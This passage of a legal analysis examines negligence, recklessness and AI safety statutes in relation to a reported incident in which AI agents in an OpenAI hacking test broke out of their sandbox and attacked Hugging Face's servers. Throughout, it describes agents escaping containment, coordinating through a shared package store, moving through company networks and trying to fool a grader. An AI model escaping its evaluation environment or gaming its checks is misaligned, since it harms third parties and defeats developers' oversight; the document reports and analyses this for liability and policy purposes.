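A better option was to run the 198 separately, in small batches with tighter isolation and closer monitoring. This would have taken longer but preserved the measurement. OpenAI could also have let agents report that a task seemed broken and stop. Some would have given up on tasks they could have solved, so the score might have been a little low.

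OpenAI is now training its models to identify a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely, using graders that reward these behaviors. But a test of maximum ability still has to be safe for a model that hasn't learned them.

Run length poses a similar problem. OpenAI let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow, and those that reasoned longer were more likely to end up on the message board. Shorter runs would have been safer, but they wouldn't have shown what the models could do with more time. A developer that needs long runs on very hard tasks has a stronger reason to spend money on isolation and monitoring, which don't limit what it can learn from the test.

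### Unknown odds and the value of testing

Nobody could have calculated p0 on 7 July. The attack surprised even one of the outside investigators, as the title of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* shows. The effect of a precaution is also uncertain. Choi notes that software engineers have long disagreed about which practices are reasonable, with little evidence that any one approach is clearly safer.

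This is a serious objection to treating the formula as a calculation, but Hand didn't use it as one. He introduced the algebra with the word "possibly" and gave no value for any of the letters. He decided the case on the ground that one could expect hurried crews in a busy wartime harbor to be careless now and then.

The break-even point also makes the uncertainty easier to deal with, because a developer only has to judge whether a precaution would lower the chance of an intrusion by more than B ÷ L, not whether that chance is 8% or 30%. A rough judgment is enough for a stop of a few hours, since the threshold is so low. Reasonable people could disagree about a halt of several months, so a court should be slower to call the developer careless for skipping it.

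Capability tests also benefit the public, because developers use them to decide what protection a model needs before release. For example, the August tests of Astra suggested that the model might warrant a Critical rating, a level at which OpenAI's policy committed it to pausing development, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If the threat of lawsuits discouraged such tests, developers might release models without knowing how dangerous they are, which could cause far more harm than an occasional break-out.

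The public value of testing is a good argument for running hacking tests, but a much weaker one for running them without a particular precaution. The marginal form compares a test with the precaution to the same test without it. If both would give the same information, the public value cancels out. It counts as part of the burden only if the precaution would spoil, delay or prevent the test. Production instructions might spoil it, but separate package stores and a read-only monitor would not.

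Delaying a test matters less when the model will not be released. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that ran most of the agents in the attack, so postponing its test would not have left any customer with a badly protected product. The results might still have helped OpenAI prepare for later models.

### Repairs made after the attack

OpenAI's plan of 26 August covers security, monitoring, the training of its models and its response to incidents. It includes:

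- stronger sandboxes with two independent layers of network isolation, so that a single failure does not open a way out;
- automated attacks on the test environment by OpenAI's own models, to find gaps before other agents do;
- more monitoring, including decoys that reveal an intruder;
- clearer rules about who must respond to an alert, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

California's rules of evidence mostly prevent a claimant's lawyer from reading this list to a jury and asking why OpenAI had not done these things in June. Under section 1151, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Evidence Code*, if precautions taken after an event would have made it less likely had they been taken earlier, evidence of them is "inadmissible to prove negligence or culpable conduct in connection with the event".

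The usual reason for the rule is that companies might put off repairs if a jury could treat them as a confession. Advocate Magazine's *Admitting subsequent repairs into evidence* quotes this explanation from *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). The repairs may also be irrelevant, because a company that learns from an accident and improves its precautions was not necessarily careless before it.

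A shopping center case closely resembles the OpenAI dispute. In 2006, after three robberies in about five months, a jewelry store owner told the center's management that he was worried about the lack of security, according to the client alert *Evidence of Shopping Center’s Hiring of Security Service Excluded* (2014). Armed robbers later struck his store, and the center then hired a company to provide an unarmed guard. The owner sued, the trial judge kept evidence of the hiring from the jury, and the center won. The California Court of Appeal upheld the exclusion in *McIntyre v. Colonies-Pacific, LLC* (McConnell, 2014), so the earlier warnings did not make the later precaution admissible to prove negligence.

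OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Section 1151 probably still covers them, because its wording refers to when a company took the measure and what effect it would have had, not to the company's motive. But the statement weakens the policy reason for the rule, because a company that would have made the changes anyway needs no encouragement to make them.

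In *Ault*, the Supreme Court of California held that the rule does not apply to strict liability claims for defective products. The court thought that a large manufacturer worried about its reputation and future lawsuits would make the repair anyway, as *§ 13.07 Strict Liability Cases* explains. Federal courts, however, have applied their own version of the rule to such claims since a 1997 amendment. Lawyers can also offer evidence of a repair for another purpose. For example, if OpenAI told a jury that separate package stores were impossible, a claimant might be allowed to show that the company later operated without the shared one.

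OpenAI's findings about what went wrong are harder to classify than its repairs. Section 1151 refers to "measures", and the discovery that 198 tasks produced most of the trouble is not obviously one. By contrast, the 20% estimate for the cost of monitoring describes a system OpenAI expanded after the attack. If a claimant offered that figure to prove that monitoring was affordable and that OpenAI was careless not to use it, OpenAI could probably object under the section.

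But a claimant can avoid much of this problem by relying on what OpenAI did before 8 July. It already had software that read agents' reasoning in other work, so it knew monitoring was possible and roughly what it cost. It also removed the shared login before it restarted its hacking tests. Both steps came before its agents attacked Hugging Face, so neither is a later repair.

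## Industry practice, company policies and statutes as measures of care

Weighing burdens against risks gives a jury wide discretion, so lawyers on both sides look for more definite standards, usually in industry practice, statutes and the defendant's own policies. All three can be evidence of reasonable care, but a company that complies with all of them can still be careless.

### Tugs without radios

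In March 1928 two tugs, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale hit them off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Four other tugs on the same route had heard storm warnings broadcast by a radio station and taken shelter, but the Hooper and the Montrose had no working receivers and kept going.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit held the tugs' owner responsible even though no statute required such tugs to carry radio receivers and many owners did not supply them. Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the *Carroll Towing* opinion 15 years later, noted that an adequate receiver cost little. He wrote that an industry's usual practice is often reasonable, but that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a new device. Some precautions matter so much that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

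The evidence on whether coastal tugs carried radios at the time was more mixed than *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) suggests when it describes going without one as common practice. The trial judge had found that nearly all tugs carried radios, often the captain's own, whereas Hand thought that only some did. Hand therefore saw no settled custom that he had to overrule.

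California's standard jury instructions let jurors consider custom but tell them that it does not necessarily determine what a reasonable person would have done. Custom is useful evidence because a precaution most firms take is probably affordable, and one that no firm takes may be impractical.

### A problem that every laboratory has identified

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over "a challenge that’s been identified by every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times. He was commenting to the press, not presenting a legal defense. As an argument from custom, the comment is incomplete because it doesn't describe what precautions the labs usually take. Every tug owner on the Atlantic coast faced storms, and the court in The T.J. Hooper considered what they did to prepare. The comment is also unhelpful to OpenAI because it implies that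 the company knows about the problem.

OpenAI would have to show that other developers were running hacking tests in July with similar sandboxes and monitoring. The incidents at other laboratories offer some support, because they suggest that developers often failed to notice when a test could reach the internet. But they do not show that other developers let thousands of hacking agents share one package store, or let a test continue after tracing an alarm to it. Developers publish little about how they build their test environments, so both sides would probably need witnesses from OpenAI's competitors.

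Even if OpenAI could prove that its practices were normal, the jury would still have to ask whether the whole industry had fallen behind. There is reason to suspect it has, because only a few companies build frontier models, they compete on speed, and most potential victims of a break-out are outsiders who cannot take their business to a safer laboratory. The tug owner's customers in *The T.J. Hooper*, by contrast, stood to lose their own coal and so had a reason to prefer safer tugs.

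On the other hand, nobody in July 2026 was selling a sandbox guaranteed to contain a frontier model, whereas anyone could buy a radio in 1928. An industry also learns partly from accidents, and this one was the first of its kind. These points help OpenAI less where it already had the precaution, as with its monitoring software.

### Ordinary care or professional care

The discussion so far has assumed that a jury would judge an AI developer as it judges a truck driver. Courts treat doctors and lawyers differently. They usually ask whether a doctor followed an established custom of the profession, not whether a jury thinks the custom is wise. If the profession has several schools of thought, a doctor who follows a minority school has taken due care, even if most doctors strongly disagree with that school.

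Choi suggests that this customary standard may suit AI developers better than ordinary reasonableness, because their practices are changing quickly and differ between applications. It would still allow liability for obviously unacceptable practices. It would also make AI experts explain in court their industry's customs, which outsiders otherwise have trouble finding out.

Under the ordinary standard, an evaluation team must know what a reasonably prudent AI developer would know. Choi thinks the law might require a person who builds models to have the equivalent of a doctorate in machine learning, although someone who only cleans training data could meet a lower standard. By the same reasoning, a team that tests hacking agents would need to know both computer security and AI well. A jury could then decide that a shared package store was unreasonable even if every laboratory used one.

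Under the professional standard, the same team would call experts who run similar tests. If some respectable laboratories gave each agent its own package store and others used a shared one with strict controls, the team could defend either choice. It could probably also defend including tasks that no model had solved, since testers have good reasons to include them. Continuing the run after the alarm of 27 June would be harder to defend, unless the team found experts willing to say that competent testers let a run continue when its agents are moving through the company's network.

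I think the professional standard is a bad fit for this kind of harm. A patient chooses a doctor and can ask about the treatment, but Hugging Face did not choose OpenAI and knew nothing about the test. Medicine also has licensing, and thousands of practitioners who mostly do not compete to build the same product. If a handful of AI companies set the custom, each benefits from an undemanding one. Choi doubts that licensing is essential to a profession but acknowledges that many other commentators think it is.

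The professional standard does have an advantage in dealing with a problem raised by Fathom, an AI governance organization. Fathom sympathizes with a juror who must decide whether an AI company chose its tests and protections reasonably ten years earlier, in a young and messy field. By the time the court rules, the technology may have changed so much that developers can learn little from the ruling about what to do next. Fathom wants experts to update the standards continually and give companies clear ways to meet them in advance.

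That is a good argument for written standards on sandboxes and monitoring. It is a weaker reason to distrust a jury in this case, because much of the dispute is about ordinary management. Jurors do not need to understand reinforcement learning to judge whether someone should have responded differently to an alarm.

Written standards also have to be specific enough to settle what care was reasonable. Kierans and colleagues, one of whom worked at Hugging Face, argue that voluntary standards already have legal force because courts can use them to decide what is reasonable. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. But Choi points out that this framework lists broad values such as safety and resilience, leaves the thresholds to "human judgment" and states that experts do not agree on how to measure them. A jury could not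 use it to decide how a developer should have isolated a hacking agent.

### When a company breaks its own rules

A company's own safety rules are often more specific, and they can show that the company knew about a danger and considered a precaution practical. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which concerned a collision with a police car on an emergency call, the Supreme Court of California held that the jury should have seen the police department's own bulletins on safe driving.

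But some companies set themselves a higher standard than the law does. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped in the garden section of an Indiana store. The trial judge told the jury that breaking the store's rules tended to show the degree of care that Wal-Mart regarded as ordinary. The Supreme Court of Indiana ordered a new trial because, although jurors could consider the store's manual, the instruction invited them to measure Wal-Mart against its own opinion of ordinary care. Wal-Mart might have decided to do more than the law required, and the court did not want to discourage companies from doing that.

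The nearest equivalent to a store manual for frontier developers is a safety framework, the published policy that explains how a company tests for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks of the three leading American developers differ considerably:

| Framework | Testing | Security and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Tests before major releases, and for significant new agents that OpenAI uses only internally | A High model needs strong security and, before release, adequate safeguards. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development |
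| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026 version) | Regular public reports on the risks of its models, including models in internal use | Published safety and security goals, in place of an earlier promise to pause if safeguards fell short |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) | Tests for "critical capability levels", with earlier warning thresholds | Security that rises with ability, and a safety review before release. For some research abilities, a review also before large internal deployments |

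These policies deal mainly with release decisions and with theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. They contain much less about protecting outsiders from a model during a test. OpenAI had rated its leading models High, not Critical, so the duty to have safeguards during development did not clearly apply in July. Following the framework is therefore weak evidence that the July test was safe. Developers revise these policies often, so a court would need the text in force when OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July.

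Whether a company followed its own policy can depend on the policy's wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misaligned behavior that OpenAI's framework required for a model rated High for hacking. OpenAI replied that it had complied because the framework required those protections only for a model that could also work autonomously over long periods, though it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute concerned a release rather than a break-out, but it shows that a company can benefit from unclear wording in its own policy. The Attorney General of California now alleges more generally that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies.

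Since January 2026, a developer that breaks its own safety framework can also be breaking California law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies most of its rules to frontier-model developers with annual revenues above $500 million. They must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, depending on its severity.

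Strict rules could become a liability for the company that writes them, so a cautious lawyer would advise vaguer wording. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including cybersecurity and the risks of internal use, but it mostly does not specify what the company has to promise. If one company promises that a person will review every alarm within 30 minutes and another promises to "take alarms seriously", only the first can clearly break its promise.

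*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a similar incentive. If a company must report the results of a risk assessment but can decide how thorough the assessment is, it has a reason to do a poor one or none at all.

KQED cites a Future of Life Institute assessment which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development near certain danger thresholds. This does not show that fear of liability was the reason, because a company worried about falling behind its rivals has a strong motive to drop such a commitment whatever the courts do.

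SB 53 makes it a little harder to weaken a framework quietly, because a company must publish any material change and its justification within 30 days. Deleting a rule also does not remove the duty of reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues argue that detailed records can protect a careful developer. They cite research on nuclear energy in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good documentation of safety practices could reduce liability and make insurance easier to get.

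The approach in *Wright* seems fairest. A jury should learn that a company had a rule and broke it, because this is relevant to what the company knew and what it could do. The judge should also tell the jury that the rule may have required more than reasonable care. Companies would still have an incentive to write vague rules, but the legislature could reduce it by setting a minimum that every framework has to meet.

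### What SB 53 requires for an internal test

SB 53 imposes no general duty of reasonable care and mainly requires companies to disclose information. In the bill's opening findings, the California Legislature says that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but it leaves that duty to other laws.

A developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm, which the statute generally sets at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage. The July attack does not qualify under any of those. The remaining kind has several conditions:

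- the model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring;
- this happens outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior";
- the way it happens demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the text excludes only tests designed to bring out deception. OpenAI designed its test to bring out hacking. Arnold and Llerena also think the exclusion arguably does not apply.

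When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The METR and Redwood review later found that hundreds of agents had worked on ways to fool a grader, which makes the deception condition easier to meet. But the grader apparently did not exist, so OpenAI could argue that there was no control for the agents to get around.

The condition about catastrophic risk is harder to meet. The attack involved two things the statute lists as routes to catastrophe: a cyberattack without human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But the known damage was far below $1 billion, and Arnold and Llerena consider the link to mass harm too remote to satisfy the condition easily. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the attack did not meet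 the reporting threshold.

Even a mandatory report might have revealed little, because it need only include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. OpenAI's voluntary announcement on 21 July contained more than that and came well within the 15-day reporting period.

SB 53 also reaches unreleased models by requiring a company's framework to explain how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months. Running tens of thousands of agents in a test is probably internal use, although the statute does not define the term. But these duties, too, cover only catastrophic risk, so a developer could satisfy them and still have no plan for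 an intrusion that costs another company $5 million.

### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, first proposed a stronger bill, SB 1047. Choi quotes that bill as referring to a developer's "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage.

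SB 1047 would have applied earlier in development than most AI laws. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down completely. Some later duties would not have applied to a model used only for training or reasonable evaluation, so the bill treated tests somewhat differently from releases.

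Its definition of a reportable incident was also broader. It included a model acting on its own in a way that no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. It did not require an injury or any deception by the model. The July attack would have been much more likely to qualify, though OpenAI could still have disputed that it increased the risk.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to KQED, he objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only models trained with very large amounts of computing power. In July 2026, Wiener told KQED that SB 53 was still a strong law. By September, Pho reports, Wiener was saying Newsom should have chosen the original draft.

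I doubt that the duty of care in SB 1047 would have changed much for Hugging Face, because California's ordinary negligence law already requires reasonable care and applies to much smaller losses. It would have mattered more to the state, because the Attorney General could have sued over a violation that created an imminent threat to public safety before anyone was hurt.

### New York and the European Union

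New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, resembles California's law and uses the same definition of a critical safety incident, but it gives developers 72 hours to report one. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles the subjects in its framework, which may leave less room for vague promises than California's wording. Breaking the framework can cost a developer up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

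The act did not apply to the July attack. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A research model that stays in a data center in another state might not be covered.

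The European Union's AI Act covers more models than the California and New York laws. Kierans and colleagues explain that it presumes a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in those states. Companies that provide such models in the EU must test them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, protect them with adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents.

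However, the act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on the unreleased research model, so regulators would have a better case for applying the act to the commercial model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that helps companies comply with the act, is more specific. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed it in 2025. It calls for risk management throughout a model's life and gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Its security measures include sandboxes around models, but these are meant to stop insiders, including the models themselves, from stealing or sabotaging the weights, so a sandbox could work as intended and still let an agent attack a third party.

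The EU's rules for these models had applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack.

| Law | Does it set a standard of care? | What must a developer report? | First report due | Does it reach tests of unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Among other things, unrequested behavior that increases the risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Yes, with exceptions for evaluation |
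| SB 53 | No, but companies must follow their own frameworks | Death, injury, catastrophe, or certain kinds of deception | 15 days | Yes, but only for catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act, as amended | No, but companies must follow their own frameworks | The same as SB 53 | 72 hours | Yes, if the model has a link to New York |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Partly, through duties to reduce risk and secure models | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches under the code | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Doubtful if the model never goes on the market |

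Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, with the same definition of an incident, according to Arnold and Llerena. So all three American statutes leave roughly the same gap.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another party's security controls and expose its confidential information. This closely describes the Hugging Face attack, but it would not cover a break-out that disrupted another company's systems without exposing confidential information.

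The request came ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year. In late October, lawmakers were still asking AI executives and experts what the state should do (Leathley, 2026, *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). The next month, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California still needed to fix.

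SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates by 1 January 2027 to the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. The department does not have to consider which incidents those companies must report.

### Breaking a safety law, and obeying one

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a claimant who shows that the defendant broke a safety law may not need to argue about custom or the cost of precautions, because breaking the law counts as a failure to take ordinary care. If a driver runs a red light, for example, the claimant does not have to prove that a careful driver would have stopped.

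Under section 669 of the California Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if four conditions hold: the defendant broke a statute, ordinance or regulation; the violation caused death or injury to a person or property; the accident was of a kind the law was meant to prevent; and the victim belonged to the group the law was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done.

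The requirement about the kind of accident comes from cases like *Gorris v. Scott* (1874). English rules required ships to carry livestock in pens. A shipowner provided none, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the claim failed because the rule was meant to stop disease from spreading among the animals.

A claimant would have similar trouble using SB 53 against OpenAI. The reporting duty would not help, because failing to report an attack cannot have caused it. A better argument would be that OpenAI broke its framework, and therefore the statute, by running the test as it did. But SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, and a court could easily decide that the statute was not meant to prevent a limited intrusion into one company's servers. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, but a private claimant may still be able to use a violation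 as evidence of carelessness.

Laws against hacking look more promising because they exist to protect companies like Hugging Face. An expert quoted by KQED says a foreign state that did the same thing would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. But that law generally requires a person to access a computer intentionally, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers.

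A defendant's compliance with a statute helps the defense less than a violation helps the claimant. Choi says that complying with official standards can be persuasive evidence of reasonable care but does not automatically prove it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both expressly preserve duties under other laws.

Courts sometimes treat compliance with regulations as enough. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a child became severely disabled after taking aspirin that carried a warning only in English, which his mother could not read. Federal and state rules required a warning in English but not in Spanish, and the Supreme Court of California declined to require more. Regulators had considered which languages a label should use, and the court thought they were better placed than judges to make that choice.

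OpenAI would find it hard to make the same argument about its test, because SB 53 does not specify how strong a sandbox must be, when to stop a run or who should watch the agents. A company can fully comply without any regulator having considered whether those precautions were adequate.

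## Ordinary negligence, gross negligence and recklessness

A jury that finds a company failed to take reasonable care may also have to decide how serious the failure was. The Attorney General of California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. A company is negligent if it missed signs it should have noticed. If it understood the signs and ignored them, it may have been reckless, which can multiply what it has to pay.

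### A drowning at a summer camp

In 2002 Katie Janeway, a 14-year-old with epilepsy and cerebral palsy, attended a summer camp run by the City of Santa Barbara. Her mother had told the city that Katie was prone to seizures, often in water, so the city assigned a counselor to watch her closely when she swam. On the second swimming day, Katie had a mild seizure outside the locker room. The counselor sent a colleague to tell a supervisor, who said the report never arrived. After watching Katie for about 45 minutes and hearing nothing back, the counselor decided the seizure was over and let her swim. The counselor later looked away for no more than 15 seconds, and Katie disappeared under the water. She died the next day.

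Katie's mother had signed a form releasing the city from liability for negligence. In the California Supreme Court's *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the judges held that a release for a sports or recreation program generally cannot cover gross negligence. They distinguished three grades:

- Ordinary negligence is a failure to use the care that a reasonable person would use in similar circumstances to protect others.
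- Gross negligence is a "want of even scant care", or else conduct that falls extremely far below the ordinary standard.
- Recklessness is intentionally doing something so unreasonable and dangerous that the person knows or should know that harm is "highly probable", even if they don't want it to happen.

The court agreed to decide only what the release covered, but the facts show how hard it can be to grade negligence. The city gave Katie her own counselor, which is more than scant care. It also let her swim soon after a seizure, when a report of the seizure had not passed from one employee to another.

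Juries usually make this judgment because gross negligence is generally a question of fact, according to Justia's *CACI No. 425. “Gross Negligence” Explained*, which reproduces California's model instruction. Two 2015 cases against the same gym chain show when judges decide the question themselves. In *Grebing v. 24 Hour Fitness*, a clip on an exercise machine failed and injured a man. The gym employed a technician and had staff inspect the equipment daily, so the court held that no jury could find gross negligence. In *Jimenez v. 24 Hour Fitness*, a woman fell off a treadmill and hit her head on a machine less than four feet behind it, although the manufacturer called for six feet of clear space. The court let that claim go to a jury.

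Routine maintenance protected the gym in *Grebing* but was not enough in *Jimenez*, where there was evidence that the gym had ignored a specific precaution against a specific danger.

### What recklessness adds

The second Restatement of Torts defines recklessness by the size of the risk, while the third also includes the burden of avoiding it. Under section 500 of the Restatement (Second), from 1965, the person must know, or have reason to know, facts showing that the risk is substantially greater than one that would make their conduct merely negligent. Under section 2 of the Restatement (Third), a person is reckless if they know of the risk, or know facts that make it obvious, and the burden of a precaution is so small relative to the risk that failing to take it shows indifference.

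In the invented figures from the discussion of precautions, an intrusion would cost $20 million and stopping a test for a few hours would cost $50,000. If the stop lowers the probability of an intrusion by 10 percentage points, it prevents an expected loss of $2 million, 40 times its cost. A developer that knows of the danger and still refuses to stop looks indifferent to it. A two-week pause that costs $3 million and prevents an expected loss of $4 million is also worth making, but skipping it looks more like poor judgment than indifference.

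California's definition is more demanding in one respect, because harm must be highly probable. In the earlier example of 20,000 agents, the chance of a break-out was about 18%. Few people would call that highly probable, but ignoring it could still be reckless under the Restatement (Third) if the burden of a precaution was small enough.

The American Law Institute wrote both definitions mainly for physical harm. A claimant would have to persuade a court to extend them to an intrusion that injured nobody.

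### Malice and punitive damages

Recklessness does not automatically lead to punitive damages. *Civil Code section 3294*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires "clear and convincing evidence" of oppression, fraud or malice, which is a higher standard of proof than the usual "more likely than not".

Malice means either intending to injure someone or engaging in "despicable conduct" with a willful and conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety. Justia's *California Civil Jury Instructions (CACI)* (2017) quotes a court as explaining that conscious disregard can be enough for malice when a defendant is aware of the probable dangerous consequences and willfully fails to avoid them. Conscious disregard therefore requires actual awareness of the danger, whereas a defendant can be reckless because the danger was obvious.

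The standard example is a drunk driver. In *Taylor v. Superior Court* (1979), the Supreme Court of California held that driving while intoxicated can amount to malice if the circumstances show conscious disregard of the probable dangers. The driver had allegedly already caused a serious accident while drunk. An earlier accident makes it much harder for a defendant to say that the danger never occurred to him.

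A safety program helps a company defend against punitive damages, even if the program fails. In September 2015, a tree touched a power line owned by the utility PG&E and started the Butte Fire. PG&E had hired contractors to inspect and trim trees near its lines. The California Court of Appeal found no factual dispute that could make the company liable for punitive damages under section 3294. The claimants could show that the program had failed, but not that PG&E had knowingly disregarded the danger.

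The rule that an officer, director or managing agent must be at fault, reproduced in LegalFina's *Section § 3294*, also protects companies. California courts have interpreted "managing agent" to mean someone with real discretion over corporate policy. An on-call engineer would not normally qualify, even if the engineer's carelessness makes the company liable for ordinary damages.

If a claimant gets past these obstacles, the US Constitution limits punitive damages. The US Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation will be valid. If an intrusion cost its victim $5 million, punitive damages could therefore reach roughly $45 million.

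### What changes with the grade

The table gives the usual position in California.

| Grade | Waiver signed in advance | Money | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Often valid for recreation, but not for services such as hospital care | Compensation | Insurers can cover it |
| Gross negligence | Generally invalid for recreation | Compensation, and higher penalties under some statutes | Insurers can cover it |
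| Recklessness | Generally invalid for recreation | Compensation, and punitive damages if the evidence also proves malice | Insurers can cover it unless the act was willful |
| Malice | Invalid for willful injury | Compensation and punitive damages | Insurers cannot cover punitive damages or willful harm |

Waivers matter mainly between companies that have a contract. A developer's customer might need to prove gross negligence to avoid a waiver, but Hugging Face would not, because it never agreed to bear the risk of OpenAI's tests.

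The insurance column shows what insurers may legally cover, but a policy may cover less. Zick (2026), in *When AI Becomes The Hacker*, advises companies to check whether their cyber insurance excludes AI-driven incidents and whether it pays when their own AI system breaches someone else's system. An insurer could refuse to pay for a break-out because the policy excludes AI-driven incidents or doesn't cover breaches of other people's systems, no matter how careful the developer had been.

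The grade of fault also affects civil penalties. California is seeking up to $2,500 for each violation of its unfair-competition law (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state does not have to prove conscious disregard, but evidence of it could raise the total because judges consider willfulness, among other factors, when they set these penalties.

### Deepwater Horizon

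On 20 April 2010, an oil well operated by BP blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven men died, and the well leaked for nearly three months.

Earlier that evening, the crew had tested whether the cement in the well was holding. They lowered the pressure in the well and watched for signs of oil or gas entering. One pipe showed no pressure, but the drill pipe showed 1,400 pounds per square inch, which meant the seal was probably leaking. The crew accepted a theory that explained the reading away and treated the test as a success. About an hour before the explosion, a BP supervisor on the rig discussed the mismatch by phone with an engineer onshore. The engineer doubted that a properly arranged test could give those readings, but neither of them had the crew repeat it.

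Carl Barbier, a federal judge in New Orleans, ruled in September 2014 that BP had been grossly negligent. BP had argued that gross negligence requires a guilty state of mind as well as an extreme departure from ordinary care. Barbier disagreed, but found that BP had been reckless anyway. He also held that a series of careless acts can add up to gross negligence even if none of them is extreme by itself. He found Transocean, which owned the rig, and Halliburton, which had supplied the cement, merely negligent. He put 67% of the fault on BP, 30% on Transocean and 3% on Halliburton.

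Under the Clean Water Act, the maximum penalty was $1,100 per barrel of oil spilled, or $4,300 if the spill resulted from gross negligence or willful misconduct. Barbier later put the spill at 3.19 million barrels when calculating the penalty, so his finding raised BP's maximum from about $3.5 billion to about $13.7 billion. BP agreed to pay $5.5 billion, well above the maximum for ordinary negligence.

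The same conduct did not make BP liable for punitive damages under the maritime law Barbier applied. Operational staff made the reckless decisions, and he could not attribute those decisions to corporate policy or to a policymaking official. California's rule about managing agents could similarly protect an AI developer from punitive damages even if its staff were seriously at fault.

The OpenAI responders who let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June were somewhat like the BP staff, in that they had the alarming information and drew the wrong conclusion. But the drilling crew ran their test specifically to detect a leak, and the industry knew what abnormal pressure meant. OpenAI's responders had no established way to interpret hundreds of agents leaving each other notes in a package store, although they also had evidence that the agents were moving through the company's network.

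### Delta and CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed more than eight million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines canceled about 7,000 flights and sued. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta alleges that CrowdStrike released the update "without minimal testing" and did not roll it out in stages.

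In May 2025, Georgia state judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to pursue claims against CrowdStrike for gross negligence, computer trespass and a narrowed version of its fraud claim. KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* quotes her as saying that, on Delta's account, CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update "on one computer before its deployment". Georgia law defines gross negligence as the absence of even slight diligence, and testing the update on one computer would have required very little diligence.

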